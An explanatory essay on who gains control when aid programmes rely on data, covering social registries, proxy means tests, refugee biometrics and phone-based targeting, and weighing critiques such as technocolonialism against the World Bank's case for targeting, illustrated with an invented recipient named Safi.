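# Power, data and development: who gains control when aid programmes run on data

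## How data decide who gets aid

Governments and aid agencies in poorer countries increasingly use computer records to decide who receives food, cash or subsidised health care. A record may hold a family's answers to a survey, a scan of an iris, or a phone company's log of calls. Researchers use the term datafication for the wider process of turning people's lives and circumstances into records that computers can store and analyse. According to the World Bank's *Social Registries as Digital Platforms for Inclusive Service Delivery* (2025), 62 countries had a working social registry in 2024, a database of households that several benefit programmes use to decide eligibility. Those registries covered 1.1 billion people. Madianou's *The biometric assemblage* (2019) reports that by 2018 UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had taken biometric records such as fingerprints and iris scans from more than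 7.1 million people, eight in ten of the refugees it had registered.

Few programmes can pay everyone, so most use targeting, which means choosing which households receive a benefit. Officials in rich countries can look up an applicant's tax or payroll record. Officials in Kenya have to estimate income, because more than 80 percent of workers there have informal jobs that leave no such record, according to *A new AI system determines healthcare costs in Kenya*, an investigation by the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports.

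Researchers disagree about who gains control from these systems. Critics argue that decisions move from poor people and their governments to donors and technology suppliers, the companies that provide a programme's software, biometric equipment, payments or data. The media scholar Mirca Madianou makes this argument in her theory of technocolonialism. Defenders reply that the same records let a government find people its officials used to overlook. Much of the disagreement depends on practical details of how a programme runs.

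### One household's path

Safi is an invented recipient (a person or household that receives aid or applies for it). She is a widow who sells charcoal and lives with her four children and her mother under a thatched roof. After a drought, a foreign government pays for monthly cash grants in her district. The national ministry of social affairs selects the households, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) arranges the payments, a contractor supplies the fingerprint readers and the database, and a phone company transfers the money. Real programmes divide this work in many ways. In a refugee camp, for example, a UN agency often selects the households. The order of the steps varies less. *Global Insights on Social Registries* (Guven, Yeachuri and Almenfi, 2025), a World Bank survey of 131 countries, describes a common chain from outreach and registration through assessment and payment to handling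 grievances.

First, an interviewer from the ministry registers the household, using a tablet to record the names, ages and identity numbers of the six people in the house, Safi's phone number, and her answers to several dozen questions about the roof, the water source, schooling and possessions. The ministry holds all of this in its social registry. Depending on the contract, the contractor that maintains the servers may be able to read it too. The donor normally sees only totals.

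If Safi is at the market on the day of the survey, she may wait years for the next one. In the 22 countries for which Guven and colleagues have figures, ministries that depend on mass surveys update their registries every 3.7 years on average. Other governments let people apply whenever they need to, at an office or by phone. In 2020, Pakistan's government used text messages to collect eligibility information and send back results for an emergency cash programme meant to reach 15 million families, according to the World Bank's *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*.

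The next step is biometric registration, which records fingerprints, irises or faces so that a person can be recognised later. An operator scans the fingers of Safi and her mother. The contractor's software converts each scan into a template, a string of numbers that a computer can compare with other templates, and searches the database to check whether either of them has enrolled before. The ministry holds the templates in this programme, though in many refugee camps UNHCR would hold them. Depending on the format, another company's software may not be able to read them.

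The ministry then uses a formula to estimate, from Safi's survey answers, that each member of her household consumes goods and services worth 4,403 a month in local currency. The cut-off is 4,500, so she qualifies. Her score is new data that she did not supply and may never see. The ministry keeps it and passes a list of households that qualify to WFP.

To pay Safi, WFP sends the phone company her name, her phone number and the amount. The company credits her mobile-money account and records when and where she withdraws the cash. It already had her call detail records, which show who contacted whom, when, for how long and through which phone mast.

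Some programmes also check identity at the point of payment. Safi would put her finger on a reader in an approved shop, and software would compare the new scan with her stored template. Madianou describes a working version in Zaatari, a camp for Syrian refugees in Jordan. Refugees get a text message when their aid is ready. At the supermarket till, the refugee looks into a camera, the scan goes to a UNHCR database, and a match releases an electronic payment from WFP to the shopkeeper. Every purchase adds to a record of where a person was and when, which in Zaatari two UN agencies and a merchant help create.

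A year later a charity replaces Safi's thatch with iron sheets. The ministry surveys the district again, her estimated consumption rises to 4,866, and the grants stop, although she eats no better. She calls a complaints line. The operator, who works for another contractor, logs her name, number and grievance, and can correct a misspelt name or a wrong household size. But the survey recorded her roof correctly, and nobody on the complaints line can change the weight that the formula gives to iron sheets. Safi gets a receipt, the ministry receives the complaint, and the donor receives a monthly count of complaints.

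### Choosing households and recognising people

The formula that dropped Safi is a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or consumption from visible facts such as its roof, size and possessions. Two World Bank economists set out the method in 1995: Grosh and Baker, in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs*, applied the term to any formal algorithm that uses household characteristics to stand in for income, welfare or need. Statisticians start from a survey in which interviewers measured everything a sample of households consumed. They then run a regression, a calculation that finds the weight for each visible fact that best reproduces measured consumption across the sample. The ministry applies those weights to households whose consumption nobody has measured. A toy version for Safi's district might read:

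ln(consumption per person) = 8.60 − 0.08 × household size + 0.12 if the head finished primary school + 0.15 if the household owns a phone + 0.10 if the roof is iron

Safi finished primary school, owns a phone and lives in a household of six. The formula gives 8.39 if the house has a thatched roof, which corresponds to predicted consumption of 4,403, and 8.49, or 4,866, if the roof is iron. Because the formula predicts the logarithm of consumption, each item changes the estimate by a percentage, and an iron roof adds about 10.5 percent whoever paid for it. Kenya's actual formula has 43 variables, with separate weights for urban and rural areas, and was fitted to a 2021 survey of 17,000 households. The government uses it to set what informal workers owe for public health insurance, which is 2.75 percent of their predicted income.

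In community-based targeting, residents rank the households in their own neighbourhood. Typically a facilitator calls a meeting, explains how many places the programme has, and asks those present to order the households from poorest to richest, often by comparing two at a time. The poorest households get the places. Neighbours can take account of an illness, a debt or a son who sends money home, none of which can be seen from the condition of a house. They can also favour relatives and punish people they dislike. The method needs very little data, sometimes only the ranked list. Many programmes combine it with a formula by letting residents nominate households that the ministry then scores.

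Phone-based targeting replaces both the questionnaire and the meeting with a model that predicts poverty from mobile phone records. Researchers first interview a sample of subscribers about their living standards. They match the answers to each person's call detail records and compute hundreds of measures from them, such as the number of contacts, the share of calls abroad and the masts used at night. They then train a machine-learning model to distinguish poorer subscribers from richer ones using these measures, and the programme applies it to everybody on the network. Guven and colleagues note that Togo and the Democratic Republic of Congo turned to phone and satellite data during the Covid-19 pandemic, when they had no registry or one that covered too few people. The method is fast because no interviewer has to travel. But it can only score people who use a phone, and if a woman borrows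 her brother's handset, her calls count towards his score.

A social registry stores information about everyone who applies for aid, which programmes then use to choose recipients. A payroll lists only the people already receiving a benefit. The registry is meant to let a family answer one questionnaire instead of a separate one for each programme. Guven and colleagues count 116 programmes that use Chile's registry and 60 that use Brazil's, while several African registries serve only one. Programmes that share a registry also share the cost of collecting data, which averages $9.56 per household and ranges from $0.81 in Laos to $25 in Mauritania. However, one wrong entry in a shared registry can affect every benefit a family applies for.

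Biometric checks test whether someone is the same person who was recorded earlier; they don't measure poverty. Madianou distinguishes between verification and identification. Verification compares a live scan with one stored record, as at the till in the Zaatari refugee camp. Identification compares a scan with every record in the database, as when an agency looks for people who have enrolled twice. Identification is more likely to produce a false match, because each additional record is another chance for scans from two different people to look alike.

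### Two kinds of mistake

Suppose 20 of a village's 100 households are poor enough to be eligible for aid, and a programme has money for 20. A formula picks 20 households, but only 12 of them are eligible. It misses 8 of the 20 eligible households, so the exclusion error is 40 percent. Of the 20 households it picks, 8 are not eligible, so the inclusion error is also 40 percent. The two errors are equal whenever the number of places equals the number of eligible households, because each household wrongly chosen takes the place of one wrongly left out. Recall, the share of eligible households that the formula picks, is 60 percent.

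Suppose the donor now pays for 30 places, and the same formula picks 15 eligible households and 15 others. Exclusion error falls to 25 percent, but inclusion error rises to 50 percent. A finance ministry worried about waste will judge this change differently from a mother worried about being left out.

Published inclusion errors are not always comparable, because authors divide by different totals. Lighthouse Reports follows a convention from machine learning and divides the number of wrongly selected households by the number of all households that are not poor. In the village with 20 places, this gives 8 out of 80, or 10 percent, instead of the 40 percent calculated above for the same selection.

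### From the 1990s to the aid cuts

Proxy means tests spread from Latin America, where governments in the early 1990s wanted to soften the effect of economic adjustment on the poor without paying everyone. The older methods were crude. Grosh and Baker describe hospitals in the Dominican Republic where a social worker questioned patients about their income, sometimes while a crowd listened and joined in. In Belize, clerks set hospital fees by income bands that nobody had raised since 1967. Chile already had a points system for households, the Ficha CAS, and Grosh and Baker tested the general idea on survey data from Jamaica, Bolivia and Peru. They found that formulas missed many poor households but still reduced poverty more than untargeted payments would, because less money went to richer households. Registries followed, and Brazil's, begun in the early 2000s, became the model for many others.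 Adoption in Africa and the Middle East gathered pace after 2010.

Biometric registration of refugees began separately, as a way to fight fraud. In October 2002, UNHCR began testing iris recognition at a centre in Pakistan to catch Afghans who claimed its repatriation grant more than once (UNHCR, *Afghan "recyclers" under scrutiny of new technology*, 2002). UNHCR explained at the time that a camera captured the iris under near-infrared light and a search of the database took a second or less. Staff refused assistance to anyone who matched an earlier record. UNHCR (2003) reported that it had checked more than 200,000 people within a year.

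According to UNHCR, the iris codes in that first system were not linked to a name, age or destination, so the database could show only that a person had come before. Later systems did much more. Madianou traces the change through a 2010 policy that made biometrics part of UNHCR's identity and registration work, a global system built with the consulting firm Accenture in 2015, and plans for a portable "digital identity" that refugees could use for jobs and banking.

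Phone records entered aid work through the UN's interest in "big data". The UN set up Global Pulse, an innovation unit, in 2009. The global financial crisis had shown that policymakers could not find out in time whom a shock was hurting, according to the United Nations (2018). But phone operators, banks, card issuers and social media firms owned most of the information that might have helped, according to UN News' *The UN body with its finger on the pulse of sustainable development* (2015). Global Pulse therefore asked firms to donate data. In 2013 it worked with the phone operator Orange on a challenge that opened an anonymised set of mobile records to researchers. *Data's empire* (Isin and Ruppert, 2019) describes a project that year that used phone data to map people's movements in Senegal, in the hope of getting an early warning when livelihoods came under strain.

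A UN panel called for a "data revolution" in May 2013, and the Secretary-General appointed experts to work out what it should mean. Their report, *A World that Counts* (UN Independent Expert Advisory Group on Data Revolution, 2014), asked for common standards, new money for statistics in poor countries, and partnerships to share private data. "No one should be invisible," it concluded. The experts also warned that, without action by governments, gaps between rich and poor countries and between companies and the public would widen, and human rights abuses would grow. The programme's own sponsors thus made this argument at the start, and critics of datafication have made versions of it ever since.

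Money is now the more pressing motive for automating aid. In 2025 the United States closed its Agency for International Development and several European governments cut their aid budgets, which left agencies with fewer staff and a stronger reason to automate. It is hard to tell how much automation is due to the cuts and how much to general enthusiasm for artificial intelligence. In the foreword to the survey by Guven and colleagues, the World Bank bases its case for digital registries on broader pressures: strained public finances, conflict, climate shocks and the nearly 2 billion people who still lack any social protection. Agencies have also continued to work with companies. Geo News' *Humanitarians look to put the AI in aid* (2026) describes Disha, a UN initiative with partners including Google and McKinsey, which analyses anonymised phone data to find where people flee in a disaster.

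### Power as five decisions

"Power" is a loose word, and in arguments about aid data it can mean anything from owning a server to shaping how people see themselves. A narrower meaning is easier to test. Somebody has power over a programme to the extent that they control one or more of these decisions:

1. which facts go on record
2. who qualifies
3. who may use the data
4. who can contest a result, and with what effect
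5. who can end the system.

Choosing which facts to collect includes deciding what the form asks, whether to require a fingerprint, and whether a person who declines to give one can still be paid. These choices limit later decisions, because if the questionnaire does not ask about debt, no formula can include it. Isin and Ruppert see an old pattern here, since the officials who tried to build a census of the British Empire from the 1840s also fixed the categories into which colonial subjects had to fit.

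Deciding who qualifies means choosing the method, the weights, the cut-off and the number of places, and different bodies often make these choices. Economists may fit the weights, while a ministry sets the cut-off and a donor limits the number of places through its budget. Each can then truthfully say that it did not exclude Safi.

Permission to use the data matters because a household registers for one purpose and the record outlasts it. Of the 62 countries with registries, 29 are extending them beyond social protection, to areas such as health or education. This may spare families another interview, but it may also be function creep, the use of data for purposes other than the one for which an agency collected them. The law can rule out such reuse in advance. Guven and colleagues report that Albania, North Macedonia and Uzbekistan do not let agencies keep or share applicants' information,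 even though this makes it harder to expand aid quickly in an emergency.

To contest a result, a recipient has to know it exists, learn the reason for it, and reach someone with the authority to change it. Through Safi's complaints line, recipients could find out that there was a result but could not reach anyone with the authority to change it. A programme that answers every call within a day still gives callers no power if its staff may only correct typing errors.

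The power to end a system includes the power to cancel a contract, change supplier, delete the records or go back to paper. It is easy to overlook while a programme works well. A donor may hold this power through its funding. Half of the countries with registries have relied on outside finance or technical help to build them, including 22 of the 25 in sub-Saharan Africa. A supplier may hold it because the system runs on its software, which is one reason WFP's 2019 partnership with Palantir, an American data-analysis company, drew so much attention.

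All of these decisions predate computers. The Dominican social worker chose the questions, judged the answers and heard the appeal in front of a crowd, and her patients had little say. So a finding that recipients lack power in a digital programme does not by itself show that digitisation took power from them. Whether it did depends on who made the same decisions before, or who would make them under the most likely alternative. It also depends on practice as much as on law, because a ministry can own a registry outright and still need the contractor's engineers to extract its records.

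## The case that data programmes concentrate control

Critics of datafication think digital records have changed who makes the decisions in aid programmes, but they disagree about who has lost the most. Some point to governments, which increasingly learn about their own citizens from companies. Others point to refugees, who had little control to begin with.

### Companies that see the population first

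Linnet Taylor and Dennis Broeders made the argument about governments in *In the name of Development* (2015). They start from the data that companies collect and process as a by-product of providing mobile phone, mobile money and internet services in low- and middle-income countries. If the companies share these data, researchers and officials get information that they could not otherwise have afforded. *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), an interview with Taylor, dates the change to about 2005, when phones became common in poorer countries and analysts could start studying how people moved and spent without visiting them.

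Taylor and Broeders see two consequences. The first is that companies become development actors, because agencies that want the data must partner with whoever owns them. By 2019 Taylor went further and said that firms had moved from joining partnerships that governments set up to shaping and even starting national policies. One of her examples is Aadhaar, India's biometric identity system, which she credits to the head of the software firm Infosys. But a public authority runs Aadhaar, so the example shows a businessman's influence on a state more clearly than a company taking over from one.

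The second consequence is what Taylor and Broeders call a data double, a digital picture of a country that exists alongside its official statistics and sometimes replaces them. For example, a statistics office might publish a poverty map based on a household survey conducted every five years. A phone operator could produce a rival map every week by treating small, frequent airtime purchases as a sign of poverty, and a donor in a hurry would be tempted to use it. Unless the operator explained its method, nobody at the ministry could check how it turned purchases into an estimate. The map would also cover only the operator's customers. If a district has 1,000 poor adults, 600 of them own phones and 70 percent of those use this operator, the map describes 420 people. Taylor quotes the geographer Richard Shearmur's remark that "Big Data are not about society, but about users and markets" in response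 to researchers who have tried to estimate poverty from airtime purchases.

Taylor and Broeders describe the overall change as a shift from legibility to visibility. The political scientist James Scott used the term "legibility" in 1998 for what a state achieves when it simplifies its population enough to govern it from a distance. Johns (2019), in *From Planning to Prototypes*, lists maps, censuses and national economic plans as the usual instruments. For example, a census taker arrives in a village where people go by nicknames and farm shared fields, and leaves with a table of surnames and plots that the treasury can tax.

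A phone operator also sees a great deal, including where people sleep and how much they spend, but it has no duty to govern them or to count people who aren't its customers. This is roughly what visibility means here. Ajibola, reviewing the article for a London School of Economics blog, explains the contrast by saying that citizens have some grounds for holding a state to account when it collects data about its whole population, but much weaker grounds against a company that sees the data before the government does.

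However, Scott's states used legibility to tax and conscript the people they recorded. And in many countries the realistic alternative to a company's partial picture is an old survey or no data at all. *Seeing like a machine* describes African governments with very little ability to measure their economies, after years of corruption and structural adjustment (the spending cuts and market reforms that lenders required). Much of the work of managing those economies had already moved to charities, consultancies and private companies, which paid better.

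Taylor accepts much of this. Many people in poorer countries have no birth certificate or land title, and she thinks the new data are fundamentally important for counting them. But she argues that counting people this way is still surveillance, which usually ends up serving control even when it begins as help. It is hard to assess how usual this is, because the studies that Taylor and colleagues cite for it, by John Gilliom and Virginia Eubanks, are about welfare claimants in the United States.

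Johns argues, however, that agencies no longer wait for legibility before they act. Ministries used to run a census and draw up a plan before starting work. Agencies now follow the business practice of testing a prototype with whatever data they have. Madianou found the same practice in refugee camps, and it is important to her theory.

### Technocolonialism

Madianou introduced the term technocolonialism in 2019 to describe how digital innovation, the structures of the aid sector and market forces together renew colonial relations of dependency. *Contesting Technocolonialism* (Madianou, 2022) traces biometrics and artificial intelligence back to the methods that imperial powers developed for counting, measuring and classifying people. She doesn't think that an empire directs any of this today. She borrows the idea of the coloniality of power from the Peruvian sociologist Aníbal Quijano,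 who argued that colonial rankings of people and of kinds of knowledge outlived colonial rule.

According to Madianou, five pressures, or "logics", push agencies towards digital systems. The first is accountability. Critics have said for decades that aid agencies ignore the people they help, and a text-message line or an app looks like a remedy because recipients can use it to complain.

Agencies compete for short-term grants and must keep showing donors how many people they have reached, which Madianou calls the logic of audit. This works against accountability, because an agency can count a complaint in its report to the donor without fixing the problem.

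Companies bring the logic of capitalism to aid programmes, where they gain publicity, new markets, data and a place to test products. Madianou worries less about profit, which telecoms executives discuss openly at industry events, than about companies' ability to redefine the problem. If a phone company defines the problem of displacement as poor mobile connectivity, it can fix that without anyone having to discuss the war that caused the displacement.

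Solutionism is the belief that technology can solve complicated social problems. Madianou studied it at hackathons, where volunteers compete to write software in a day or two. At one the Vatican held in 2018, she counted only one judging criterion out of ten that concerned displacement. Judges also scored the business model, code quality and presentation.

The last logic is securitisation, by which she means that governments treat refugees as a security threat. UNHCR works under the jurisdiction of the host state and often registers refugees jointly with it. A record that lets a family collect food may therefore also help a government watch that family or send it home.

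These pressures combine in Madianou's example of a feedback app that a large intergovernmental agency used with refugees in Bangladesh. Refugees could send a comment or a short video about the aid they received. The app's website listed three purposes: tracking outputs, monitoring a project's progress, and sharing results with colleagues, governments and donors. It did not mention replying to refugees. People who had worked on other apps told Madianou that they had wanted to raise their agency's profile or prove a point to colleagues, and one aid worker called such products "sucking apps".

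Madianou thinks others take value from refugees' data, first through the feedback that agencies collect. An agency uses refugees' comments to justify its next grant and doesn't have to give the refugees anything in return. She says this would matter less if agencies acted on the feedback, but her earlier research had found a sharp gap between collecting it and acting on it.

The second way is through experiments. Madianou quotes a senior officer at WFP's innovation unit who offered start-ups between $50,000 and $100,000 to try their ideas in a developing country, with mentoring on the business model. A successful trial gives the start-up a tested product. Silicon Valley advises start-ups to "fail fast", but when a trial like this fails, much of the harm falls on the people who needed the food.

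This is good evidence of motive, because officials rarely volunteer that they built something to impress their colleagues, but it is much weaker evidence of harm. Madianou carried out 37 interviews, mainly in London, New York, Athens and Washington, and used her cases to illustrate a concept. She didn't compare refugees who had an app with refugees who had a suggestion box. She also accepted that some innovations are more troubling than others and that some are not troubling at all.

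Mirca Madianou's 2025 book, *Technocolonialism: When Technology for Good is Harmful*, draws on more than ten years of research, beginning with a year in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan. York (2026), in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*, finds the book especially persuasive on how authorities track refugees through the same networks that refugees use to reach their relatives. Madianou regards this double use as built into the system. York concludes that agencies should halt certain experiments with biometrics and artificial intelligence altogether. The double use alone does not justify that conclusion, because halting a system also takes away any benefit refugees were getting from it. An agency would have to show, camp by camp, whether the harm outweighs the benefit.

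### Data colonialism and its wider claim

Couldry and Mejias (2021), in *The decolonial turn in data and technology research*, argue that companies now continuously extract economic value from human life through data. They call this data colonialism and mean the term literally, as a new form of appropriation on a par with the seizure of land and labour that began historical colonialism. Jim Thatcher and colleagues had proposed the same phrase in 2016 as a metaphor for something capitalism does. Couldry and Mejias reply that colonial plunder fuelled industrial capitalism, and that today's taking of data may be preparing a similar change.

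Couldry and Mejias argue that anybody with a phone is a source of raw material, in Toronto as much as in Nairobi. Madianou objects that some arguments of this kind gloss over the inequality between rich and poor countries, which is central to her own theory of technocolonialism. Couldry and Mejias worry in turn about how her theory handles poor people in rich countries, since agencies and companies extract data from them too. If technocolonialism covers those people, it loses its special tie to the global South. If it doesn't, Madianou needs to explain why it excludes such similar treatment.

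Madianou's narrower theory seems to fit aid programmes better. Few companies would pay much to learn that Safi, the charcoal seller who lost her grant, has an iron roof. Her record is instead useful for a payment list, an audit trail and the agency's next application for funds. Data colonialism better describes what a phone company might do with her call records, which it would have collected whether or not she received aid.

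### Harm through inclusion

For years, researchers who studied technology and poverty worried about the digital divide, the gap between people who had phones and computers and people who did not. Richard Heeks, a scholar of digital development, argued in 2022 that this was no longer enough, because most people in poorer countries now belong to some digital system and the terms on which they belong can also widen inequality. His term for this, adverse digital incorporation, describes a system in which a better-off group extracts disproportionate value from the work or resources of a poorer one. *The platformisation of global development* (Brooks, 2024) applies the term to data programmes in development.

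Heeks argues that some people join such a system because they don't know about its drawbacks, while others are compelled to, as when a government requires a digital identity for public services. Many join because they have no better option. A family shut out of jobs and banks will accept bad terms from whoever is left, so the old problem of exclusion leads to the new one. The terms stay bad after people join because somebody else designed the system, has more money and expertise, has more legal protection, or can easily replace any one participant.

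People may experience the same system very differently. Most middle-class Indians depend little on the state for services and can use their money and contacts to get round a fault in Aadhaar, but a poor family that needs Aadhaar to collect rations lacks the money and contacts to do so.

Heeks accepts that the poorer group may gain something, which makes his idea more plausible but harder to test. If Safi gets her grant and the agency gets a bigger budget, we can't tell whether her share is disproportionately small, because he gives no general measure of a fair share. He also built his model from cases that already looked unequal, so it can explain how people come to harm but can't show how often they do. And he leaves open whether digital technology itself makes unequal terms more likely or only reproduces older inequalities.

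He suggests a useful check, which is to look for another design that would do the same job. Some projects that map informal settlements send in outsiders, who take the data away and publish them online for others to use. Other projects train residents to do the mapping and bring paper maps back to community meetings. Where both designs are practical, the technology is not the reason for choosing the first.

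### The argument in four steps

These writers disagree about history and about who counts as a victim. On aid, though, they share an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Aid comes to depend on digital data about recipients.
2. Only a few bodies can collect and process those data.
3. Recipients can neither bargain over the terms nor leave.
4. So control over the programme moves to those few bodies.

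An agency depends on a database if aid stops without it. An agency that could still hand out food from a paper list uses its database, however elaborate, without depending on it. Brooks mentions that in 2019 WFP suspended food distribution in parts of Yemen after the Houthi authorities, who controlled the area, refused to accept biometric registration. That supports the first premise, although WFP chose to stop and was not forced to by a technical failure. Evidence against the premise would include programmes that return to paper with little delay during a breakdown, or officials who regularly set the data aside when they choose recipients.

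*Towards a contextual and inclusive data studies*, published in Society and Space, gives the second premise general support. It argues that people produce data all over the world, but the power to use them stays at the centre because most people never get a chance to analyse data about themselves or their communities. Brooks, drawing on research by Laura Mann, describes one way this happens. International bodies have encouraged governments to centralise data and tie them to individuals. The World Economic Forum, for example, discouraged the common African practice of owning several SIM cards. One card per person makes records more useful to an aid agency, and also to any company that wants to sell to that person. Brooks argues that African governments have in effect been running an industrial policy for foreign firms, helping them to learn while domestic firms fall behind.

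But the premise that few organisations can do the work holds better for some methods than for others. Only a phone operator has call records, and few companies can search millions of iris scans. A proxy means test needs only a household survey and a regression that a trained statistician can run on a laptop, so many more organisations could do it. Evidence against the premise would include competitive tenders with several capable bidders, or a ministry that ran its registry with its own staff or moved its records to a new supplier without trouble.

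The most telling case for the third premise in Brooks comes from Kakuma, a refugee camp in northern Kenya that the researcher Gianluca Iazzolino studied. Poorer refugees there sold part of their rations to get by, and biometric checks threatened that trade. Elders suggested that refugees accept registration in return for larger rations. Iazzolino concluded that they had understood well what the system was for, and expected it to push poor families further into debt to traders from dominant clans. The checks also targeted recipients, while larger frauds higher up the supply chain got less attention.

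The elders were trying to bargain, which shows that recipients can see what is at stake. An agency that accepted such an offer or changed the terms under pressure would be evidence against the premise. So would a programme that pays people who refuse a scan as promptly as everyone else. Refusal alone is weaker evidence. Heeks notes that some refugees stay out of digital identity systems because they fear deportation, and if they go without help as a result, they are in a poor position to hold out for better terms.

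Even if all three premises are true, they don't quite show that data programmes concentrate control, because they describe only who can control a programme today. In a refugee camp, the same UN agency often made the decisions when records were kept on paper. A before-and-after comparison could contradict the critics if, for example, residents gained an effective way to appeal decisions, or a ministry used its new registry to overrule a donor.

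The phrase "those few bodies" is also too broad, because a host government, a UN agency and a software company may want quite different things, and each can sometimes block the others. Brooks, again following Mann, argues that state power tends to grow, since the data that make people visible to companies and aid agencies can also make opposition groups visible to a regime. Brooks therefore rejects the view, often implied by critics, that companies gain what states lose. A government may depend more on foreign suppliers while gaining power over its own citizens.

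### Old records and the word "colonial"

Cieslik and Margócsy (2022), in *Datafication, Power and Control in Development*, define datafication to cover paper as well as computers, and argue that colonial empires, national governments and trade organisations practised it for centuries. They argue that political and economic pressures drove it each time, with whatever technology was available. In their view, both enthusiasts and critics, including Taylor and Broeders, are wrong to treat datafication as a recent product of digital technology.

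This is a serious objection to any claim that computers created the problem. It is less of a problem for Madianou, because she already traces biometrics to imperial methods of counting. But it makes the fourth step of the argument harder to establish, since a critic who stresses how long powerful bodies have held the records can't easily also say that digital systems transferred power to them. History then supports at most the claim that digital systems increased the power these bodies already had, for example by letting them search seven million irises, which a clerk with a ledger could not do.

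Cieslik and Margócsy nevertheless draw two warnings about data programmes from colonial history. First, colonial subjects often helped, under constraint, to make the records about themselves, and rulers could still turn those records against them, so taking part in a project does not guarantee how it will later be used. Second, records last, and a later owner can put them to new uses. If this is right, it is not enough to ask who controls a registry now, because its worst use may come decades later under a different government.

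Other scholars object to the word "colonial". Couldry and Mejias report that the sociologist Antonio Casilli warned in 2017 of a "neocolonialism pitfall", the assumption that any unequal relation between countries must be neocolonial. He argued that loose use of the word also portrays formerly colonised countries as mere victims of outside power. Couldry and Mejias make a related complaint about Michael Kwet, who writes about American technology companies in southern Africa. They think much of what he calls "digital colonialism" could just as well be called global surveillance capitalism.

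The same question applies to technocolonialism. If colonial history explains how agencies treat refugees, camps in Thailand, which no European power colonised, should differ from camps in Kenya or Bangladesh. If they are much the same, dependence on aid may be the main explanation. Madianou's theory can account for such similarity, because she locates the colonial inheritance in humanitarianism itself and in the causes of displacement, wherever the camp is. But almost every large aid operation then fits the theory, which makes it very hard to test.

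The colonial comparison is still useful because it draws attention to the categories on a form and to who had the authority to choose them. It also helps to explain why agencies test in Kenya what they would not try in Denmark. One of Madianou's interviewees said that aid workers do things in Africa that would get them arrested in Europe. The four steps above don't depend on the word "colonial", though. Even if it is an exaggeration, it matters whether aid depends on the data and whether recipients can leave.

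### What recipients do about it

Casilli's second complaint, that such theories turn people into victims, has some evidence to support it. *Beyond extraction*, which draws on interviews with practitioners in the global South, describes people and organisations there as active mediators of data who create value that is meaningful in their own countries. *The tears don't give you funding* reports on a library organisation with members in 34 African countries that has been exploring whether its institutions could control their own data and, through it, their relations with international donors. These examples mostly concern the second premise, about how few bodies can handle data, because a continental association has the staff and the mandate to negotiate that a widow calling a complaints line lacks.

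In her 2022 paper, Madianou considers how recipients themselves respond. She uses another of James Scott's ideas, the "weapons of the weak", which are tactics such as foot-dragging and feigned ignorance that people use when open defiance is too dangerous. After Typhoon Haiyan, aid agencies in the Philippines ran a radio service with a messaging platform to spread information. Residents preferred to use it for music and song dedications, which helped restore ties that the storm had broken. Many ignored the digital feedback channels, so the agencies' figures did not show how unhappy people were. Madianou heard about their unhappiness in ordinary conversation.

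Whether or not the theory is right, that last finding means that a low number of complaints is poor evidence of satisfaction. It is less certain that all of this behaviour was resistance. Some people may have ignored the feedback line because it was tedious, or asked for songs because they liked them. If a critic treats using a system as a sign of domination and neglecting it as a sign of resistance, nothing recipients do could count against the theory.

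York objects instead that the book's chapter on everyday resistance comes late and is underdeveloped, so the analysis deals mostly with domination. Madianou herself says that people have agency and that theories of digital power should acknowledge it, but that it falls well short of the radical change in power relations that decolonisation would require. Song requests did not change who received aid after the typhoon or who kept the records. In November 2018, Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh resisted more directly by going on strike against their biometric registration. The police responded with violence, and registration continued the next day.

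## The case that data programmes serve poor people better

People who build and fund data programmes usually begin by comparing them with what poor families would have without them. A family might depend on a local boss for a place on the aid list, wait years for the next survey, or live where there is no programme at all. A formula with known faults can look good beside any of these, so the argument depends largely on whether the comparison is fair.

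The fullest statement of this case is the World Bank's 2022 book on targeting. One of its four editors was Margaret Grosh, who helped set out the proxy means test in 1995. A summary of the book, *A New Look at Old Dilemmas* (2022), presents targeted programmes as part of universal social protection, the goal that everybody has some support when they need it. The Bank recommends no single method for all countries.

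### Making a fixed budget go further

The main argument for targeting is, in the World Bank's words, "almost arithmetic". In the earlier village, 20 of the 100 households are poor, and the formula selects 20 households, 12 of which are poor. If a programme divides $1,000 a month equally among all 100 households, each receives $10 and the poor households receive $200 in total. If only the 20 selected households share the money, each receives $50 and poor households receive $600 in total. Provided those 12 are each at least $50 short of the poverty line, the formula reduces the poverty gap (the total amount by which poor households fall below the line) three times as much as equal shares do, even though 40 percent of the households it selects are not poor.

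Running a registry takes away little of this advantage. The Bank puts the cost at 1 to 3 percent of the benefits paid in most middle-income countries with large registries, and at 7 or 8 percent in poorer countries that are just starting.

The Bank also compared cash programmes across dozens of countries. Each extra ten percentage points in the poorest fifth's share of benefits was associated with a further ten-cent reduction in the poverty gap per dollar spent. But this is roughly what we would expect from arithmetic alone, so it is weaker independent evidence than it seems. Panama's conditional cash grants were the most efficient, cutting the gap by 80 cents per dollar. Yet they reached only 27 percent of the poorest fifth of Panamanians, so a programme can be very efficient and still leave out most of the poorest people.

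In the village, too, eight poor households get nothing from the formula, when equal shares would have given them $10 each. *Measurement and Interpretation*, part of the same book, openly accepts this trade-off. If the extra money for poor families inside the programme reduces overall poverty enough, society is better off by the usual economic measures, though a family left out has good reason to disagree.

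The Bank's economists also object to treating every mistake alike. Confusing a household just below the cut-off with one just above it matters little, whereas confusing a destitute family with a comfortable one is far worse and, they argue, less common. Development Pathways, a consultancy that criticises poverty targeting, still lists high error rates among the drawbacks of proxy means tests, along with tension between neighbours. But it credits the Bank with being more reflective in 2022 than when the Bank praised the method for finding the chronically poor accurately and cheaply.

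All of this assumes that the budget cannot grow, which is realistic in many countries, at least in the short run. *Measurement and Interpretation* reports that 34 percent of people in Ethiopia were poor while social assistance covered 8 percent, and that Sierra Leone had more than ten poor people for each person covered. In such places, a grant to a richer family uses money that could have gone to a poor one. Where a country can already pay for all its poor, removing a richer family saves money but does nothing to find the poor family that the survey missed.

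The donor or finance ministry that sets a programme's budget decides how many poor families will go without before any targeting calculations begin. Some critics argue that narrowly targeted programmes lose voters' support and then shrink. The World Bank finds the evidence for this rather weak, though it accepts that targeting cannot make up for gross underfunding.

### Rules in place of patrons

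Local leaders who choose recipients can reward their supporters with places on a programme. Economists who study decentralised programmes in poorer countries have found corruption, capture by local elites, and clientelism, in which politicians trade benefits for votes. According to the World Bank, some supporters of the proxy means test value it because it replaced "highly politicized alternatives" with a process that others can repeat and check.

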